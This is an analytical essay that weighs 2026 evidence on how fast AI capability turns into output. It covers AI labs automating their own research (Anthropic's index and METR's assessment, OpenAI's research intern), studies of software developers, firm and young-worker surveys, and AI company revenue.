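Davidson expected AI's impact to follow its capability closely in AI research and to lag behind it in the wider economy. Evidence from 2026 allows a rough check of both predictions. AI companies have published figures on how much of their research AI does, and an outside organisation has examined one company's records. Other studies cover software developers, firms and young workers.

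Measuring how quickly capability turns into output would require comparing the share of a field's work that AI could take over with the share it has taken over. The two can differ even inside a laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, but they note that people might still do the work because of slow adoption or regulation. Most published figures cover only what AI already does, so the length of any lag has to be inferred.

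### AI laboratories

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's six-level scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to no human involvement. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was fully autonomous.

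Anthropic calculated these self-reported figures from its own records, such as internal messages, and used its own models to make the ratings.

The 26% is also limited evidence of how much faster research goes, because that depends on the rest of the work too. If Claude did the 26% instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If it also made another 64% of the work twice as fast, research would go 2.4 times as fast. Most of any large speedup would therefore have to come from work that people still direct closely.

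#### Has progress doubled?

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled its pace. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

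METR reviewed the risk report as part of a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, it examined the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

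The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate includes models that Anthropic has used internally but not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could suggest a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it.

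The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

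METR also tried to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before and 80% of the increase comes from AI, without AI it would be about 1.2 times as fast. This estimate is an important addition to Anthropic's earlier publications, because Tom's Hardware had pointed out in June that the company gave no breakdown of how much AI, computing power, data and human-led research each contributed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Anthropic had shown only that people program faster with AI's help.

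Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says that revealing what drives the speedup would give competitors a road map (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). There is some reason to trust METR's conclusion, because METR took no payment and the conclusion is less flattering to Anthropic's August report than Anthropic might have liked. But METR could study only what Anthropic gave it, and Anthropic refused a few of its requests.

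A doubling also doesn't prove that acceleration is self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that self-sustaining acceleration would require each ECI point to raise research productivity by 15%. Anthropic was still adding chips. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident in that assessment, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

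#### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic's figures get smaller the closer they are to actual progress.

| What has changed at Anthropic | Size of the change | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of staff using the most capable internal model | About 12 times what it would be without AI | Staff's own estimates in informal polls and interviews |
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level, in the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's count |
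| Growth of benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR's analysis of Anthropic's data |

The twelvefold figure comes from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which adds that staff had reported half that figure a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. Self-reports like these are weak evidence. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and said its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

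The eightfold figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which also says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May 2026. Counting code is more reliable than asking people how productive they feel, but AI might write more lines than necessary, or programs that nobody would have bothered to write before.

METR (2026) published a way to estimate what the extra code means for researchers as a whole. It assumes that a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, and that researchers divide their time between the two as productively as possible. Then

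researcher uplift = [*β* × *g*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1)),

where *β* is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI, *g* is how many times faster AI makes coding, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Nobody observes *g* directly. But under the same assumptions, the amount of code grows by a factor of *g*^*σ* ÷ [*β* × *g*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)], so the eightfold increase determines *g* for any chosen *β* and *σ*.

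If researchers used to spend half their time coding, they now get 2.7 to 2.9 times as much done for any *σ* between 0.5 and 2, where *σ* measures how well code can replace other work. If they spent a quarter of their time coding, they get 1.6 to 1.7 times as much done. The result depends much more on how much of their time went to coding than on *σ*.

The METR researcher Thomas Kwa uses the same reasoning to argue that work other than coding can't be a strict bottleneck. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, and researchers used to split their time equally between the two, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase would be impossible unless much of the code were waste. Some of it might be, since researchers could be using the extra code to test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Kwa presents the argument as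 his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

Code review is one reason that more code doesn't lead to proportionally more progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. The weak-link effect therefore appears even at one of the organisations best placed to avoid it.

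#### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports the claim with data from the company's own staff.

OpenAI's researchers adopted coding agents very quickly. At the start of the year, the median researcher by usage used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at the prices outside customers pay, which would come to about $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth used more than $7,000 worth a day. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less than people did.

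But agents' working hours are an input. An agent that spends eight hours on the wrong approach adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully, more than half required at least one human intervention. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July, but the writer Ramez Naam, in a September essay asking where the intelligence explosion was, read the company's results on real research tasks as flat.

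The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record high in August. OpenAI says this coincided with heavier use of its coding agent, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI. Agents still do hardly any high-level planning. OpenAI thinks they are speeding up research meaningfully, but it doesn't expect overall progress to increase as fast as these measurements.

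The best evidence of a deployment loop may be that researchers are asking other people for less technical help. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Questions in one of the main technical support channels also declined. Researchers seem to be getting this help from agents instead, which would mean AI is removing some of the everyday obstacles to its own further use.

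#### Research without a person in charge

An independent study by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), tested how well agents do when they have to do more of the thinking. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two papers for the NeurIPS conference that weren't yet public. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

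Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and both models have since had successors. Still, the result fits with OpenAI's data on planning and with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. The agents failed because the work they did wasn't good enough, not because of regulation, old computer systems or reluctant managers.

Where AI is good enough, these companies put it to use very quickly. Three of the unreleased models in METR's assessment finished training between July and October 2026, and Anthropic's staff were already using its internal models by the time the assessment ended. For AI research, Davidson's prediction has held up well so far. The companies' customers couldn't use these models, which is a small example of the withholding Davidson considered.

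### Software development

Programmers outside AI companies use many of the same tools, but their employers usually sell a product, so it is easier to see how much of their extra activity reaches customers.

In the best-known early trial, run in the first half of 2025, METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks, all in projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the trial is now mainly useful as a warning that self-reported speedups can be wrong.

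In newer data that METR (2026) published in February, programmers who had taken part in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, although the uncertainty range included no effect. Many programmers kept some tasks out of the experiment because they no longer wanted to do them without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the true speedup was probably larger. The first trial is a reason to be cautious about METR's May survey, in which technical workers estimated their own uplift.

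Later studies found large increases in activity. He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 developers and found 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposals to change a shared program. Pull requests are a better measure than opinion because they leave a record. But they vary in size and usefulness, and someone still has to decide whether to accept each one.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) tracked AI's effect from writing code through to software releases and downloads. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but the number of releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

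The weak-link calculation suggests how this could happen. If coding takes about 36% of the time needed for a release, making it 2.8 times faster and changing nothing else would make releases 1.3 times as frequent. The rest of the time might go to deciding what to build, testing it, reviewing it and waiting for approval. This is only an illustration, because the 2.8 comes from the largest effect on activity that Demirer and colleagues found, a 180% increase, and they didn't measure how programmers divide their time.

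But we shouldn't attribute the whole difference between 180% and 30% to delays caused by institutions. Reviewers may reject some of the code because it is bad, which better AI could fix. Other code may go into experiments or internal tools that nobody intends to release, which isn't really a problem.

The last loss, between releases and downloads, is harder to fix with better programming tools. People have limited time and attention, so they won't necessarily install a third more programs just because developers have published a third more. A new program might also replace a worse one. Users would then benefit without downloading more software, and the download figures would understate AI's effect.

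Programmers' use of AI also still had room to grow. On GitHub, the main website for sharing code, the share of projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026, according to Anthropic. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, accounted for 4.5% of all public changes on the site. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving it. Google's figure is much higher partly because the company builds AI and has good reason to encourage its use.

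### Firms and workers

The change has been slower among firms outside the software business, which are the majority. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, about 18% of firms were using AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. At that rate, about half a percentage point a month, it would take almost five more years for half of all firms to use AI. Growth might speed up, as it often does in the middle of a technology's spread.

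The share of firms that use AI, 22%, can overstate or understate AI's impact. A firm counts as a user if it uses AI at all, so the share doesn't measure how much work AI does there. It also counts a shop with three employees the same as a bank with 100,000, so if large firms adopt AI first, more than 22% of employees could be working for firms that use it.

In McKinsey's August 2026 survey of larger firms, 40% of those with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and the survey relies on managers' answers, so the figures aren't neutral, but the unchanged share reporting a profit effect would do little to help it sell that advice.

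Profit is also a poor measure of what AI produces. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut its costs by 10%, competition may force them to lower their prices, so that customers gain and profits stay the same. For the same reason, competition among AI companies can keep revenue from AI well below its value to users.

For a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Yotzov and colleagues asked almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected productivity and jobs. About 70% of the firms used AI, much more than in the Census survey, which shows how much the result depends on the question and the firms surveyed. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. That gain would be useful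 but very small compared with the changes in AI laboratories.

Executives may not notice small effects or may attribute them to something else, and their answers don't cover employees' unofficial use of AI. But if AI were already doing a fifth of the cognitive work in most firms, their executives would almost certainly have noticed.

#### Young workers

AI might affect employment first among young people, because firms can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff. In an August 2026 update to their study of young workers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They didn't find widespread displacement among workers in general.

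Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. Technology firms hired unusually many people during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. Their junior programmers are also among the workers most exposed to AI, so a good comparison has to separate the effect of AI from the effect of those cutbacks. AI could plausibly cause this pattern, since the well-defined tasks it does best are often the ones firms used to give to beginners.

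If AI is the cause, the finding is evidence of fast adoption in a few occupations. Hiring fewer juniors could also affect later adoption, because a firm that stops hiring them will have fewer experienced people in ten years, who would have to check the AI's work.

#### What AI could do in each job

Anthropic's usage data provides the closest thing to a public measure of capability across occupations. In a January 2026 report, Anthropic calculated how much of each job Claude could do, weighting the job's tasks by their importance and Claude's success rate. By this measure, Claude could do a large part of the work of data-entry workers and database architects. Its success rate fell as tasks got longer.

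This differs from Davidson's test because a task can succeed in a conversation without the firm being able to automate it profitably within a year. The data also cover only tasks that people chose to give Claude, presumably because they expected it to succeed. Still, if AI can already do much of a data-entry worker's job and the number of such workers hardly falls, slow adoption would be a more plausible explanation than a lack of ability.

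### Revenue

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the share of firms using AI. Benjamin Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it had been growing at an annual rate of eightfold.

Todd points out that much of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with 90% of their combined revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. The acceleration would be real only if Anthropic could maintain its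 growth rate after it became the larger company.

Revenue can grow because a company gains customers or because each customer spends more. A rough calculation suggests that higher spending per customer has been more important. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the share of American firms using AI grew by a factor of 1.2. At the rates Todd gives, OpenAI's revenue would grow 2.1- to 2.5-fold over eight months and Anthropic's 4.6-fold. If the number of paying customers had grown only as fast as that share, the average OpenAI customer would be spending about twice as much and the average Anthropic customer nearly four times as much. The exact numbers are unreliable because both companies also sell abroad and OpenAI sells a great deal to individuals, but the gap between revenue growth and adoption growth is too large for those sales to explain all of it.

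Data on individual users also suggest heavier use. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It estimated the value of each task from what freelancers charge for similar work, and found that the typical task became about 25% more valuable over those seven months. Users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That is half a working week, which looks more like reorganising a job around the tool than trying it out, and they reached that level within about a year of its release.

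#### Patel's comparison with wages

In December 2025, Patel estimated that AI companies' revenue was about one ten-thousandth of the tens of trillions of dollars that the world's knowledge workers earn each year.

If they earn $30 trillion, a ten-thousandth of that is $3 billion. But OpenAI's annualised revenue alone had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, according to its chief financial officer, so the factor was at most 1,500. Revenue has risen a lot since then. Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. In late September, Axios put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources, though a report in August had put it at only a little over $40 billion. Taking the higher figure,

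$30 trillion ÷ ($65 billion + $70 billion) ≈ 220.

The factor is about 75 if knowledge workers earn $10 trillion and about 370 if they earn $50 trillion. With OpenAI at $40 billion, the central figure is about 290.

The comparison also assumes that AI would cost as much as the people it replaced. But Patel expects AI workers to be easy to copy, and competition would then push their price far below a human wage. If AI did all knowledge work for a tenth of what people now earn, its revenue would be $3 trillion, about 22 times what it is now.

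His basic inference still holds after the correction, since $135 billion is clearly far less than firms would pay for AI that could do all knowledge work. But the gap is much smaller than he thought, and it is shrinking fast. If combined revenue grew 3.5-fold a year, it would close the 220-fold gap in a little over four years. If it grew eightfold a year, it would take about two and a half. These aren't forecasts, because few things keep growing that fast once they are a noticeable share of the world economy. But they show that low revenue in one year is weak evidence about revenue a few years later.

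### Telling the three views apart

Some of these findings fit all three views of what sets the pace. AI laboratories have adopted AI much faster than other organisations, as everyone expected. The laboratories have the best models, they don't need a regulator's permission to use them for programming, and their researchers give AI plenty of real research problems to practise on.

The losses between coding and releases don't settle much either. Narayanan can attribute them to reviewers, customers and the need to decide what is worth building. Patel can reply that a model with human abilities could also review code and choose good projects. In Sumner's port of Bun, a million automatic checks covered much of the reviewing, so the bottleneck was far smaller. But few projects have checks like that, and whether AI can do without them depends on its abilities.

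The two failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed are more informative. No institution was holding the agents back, so the failures are evidence against the idea that slow organisations explain most of what AI isn't yet doing. They best fit Patel's view, because the agents could write the code but lacked the judgement that researchers acquire over years of practice.

METR's findings count against the strongest version of the view that AI must be deployed to improve, because Anthropic's models improved faster than before, partly with the help of models that no customer had used. However, METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which are the ones Reed expects AI to get better at without outside experience. Nobody has published a comparable measure for running a restaurant or keeping a difficult supplier happy.

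Many customers have increased their spending within months of getting better models, which is evidence against the view that established habits prevent rapid growth in AI use. But Narayanan and Kapoor claim that firms take a long time to reorganise and benefit from AI, and the evidence so far supports this. Most executives report no effect on productivity, and the share of firms in McKinsey's survey reporting higher profits hasn't changed.

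Restrictions inside AI companies have had mixed effects. After OpenAI limited work on its model Astra in August, the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59% in a week across the workloads OpenAI analysed, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

A sharper test will come when Anthropic releases models as capable as the ones its staff have been using, because every customer would get the same new abilities at about the same time. If firms that have never changed their routines soon hand whole jobs to the models, the main obstacle was that earlier models weren't capable enough. If only firms that had already reorganised around earlier models do so, the obstacle was organisation. And if the new models are excellent at programming but no better at the invoice clerk's job until they have spent months doing it, Reed will have been right that AI has to learn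 a job by doing it.
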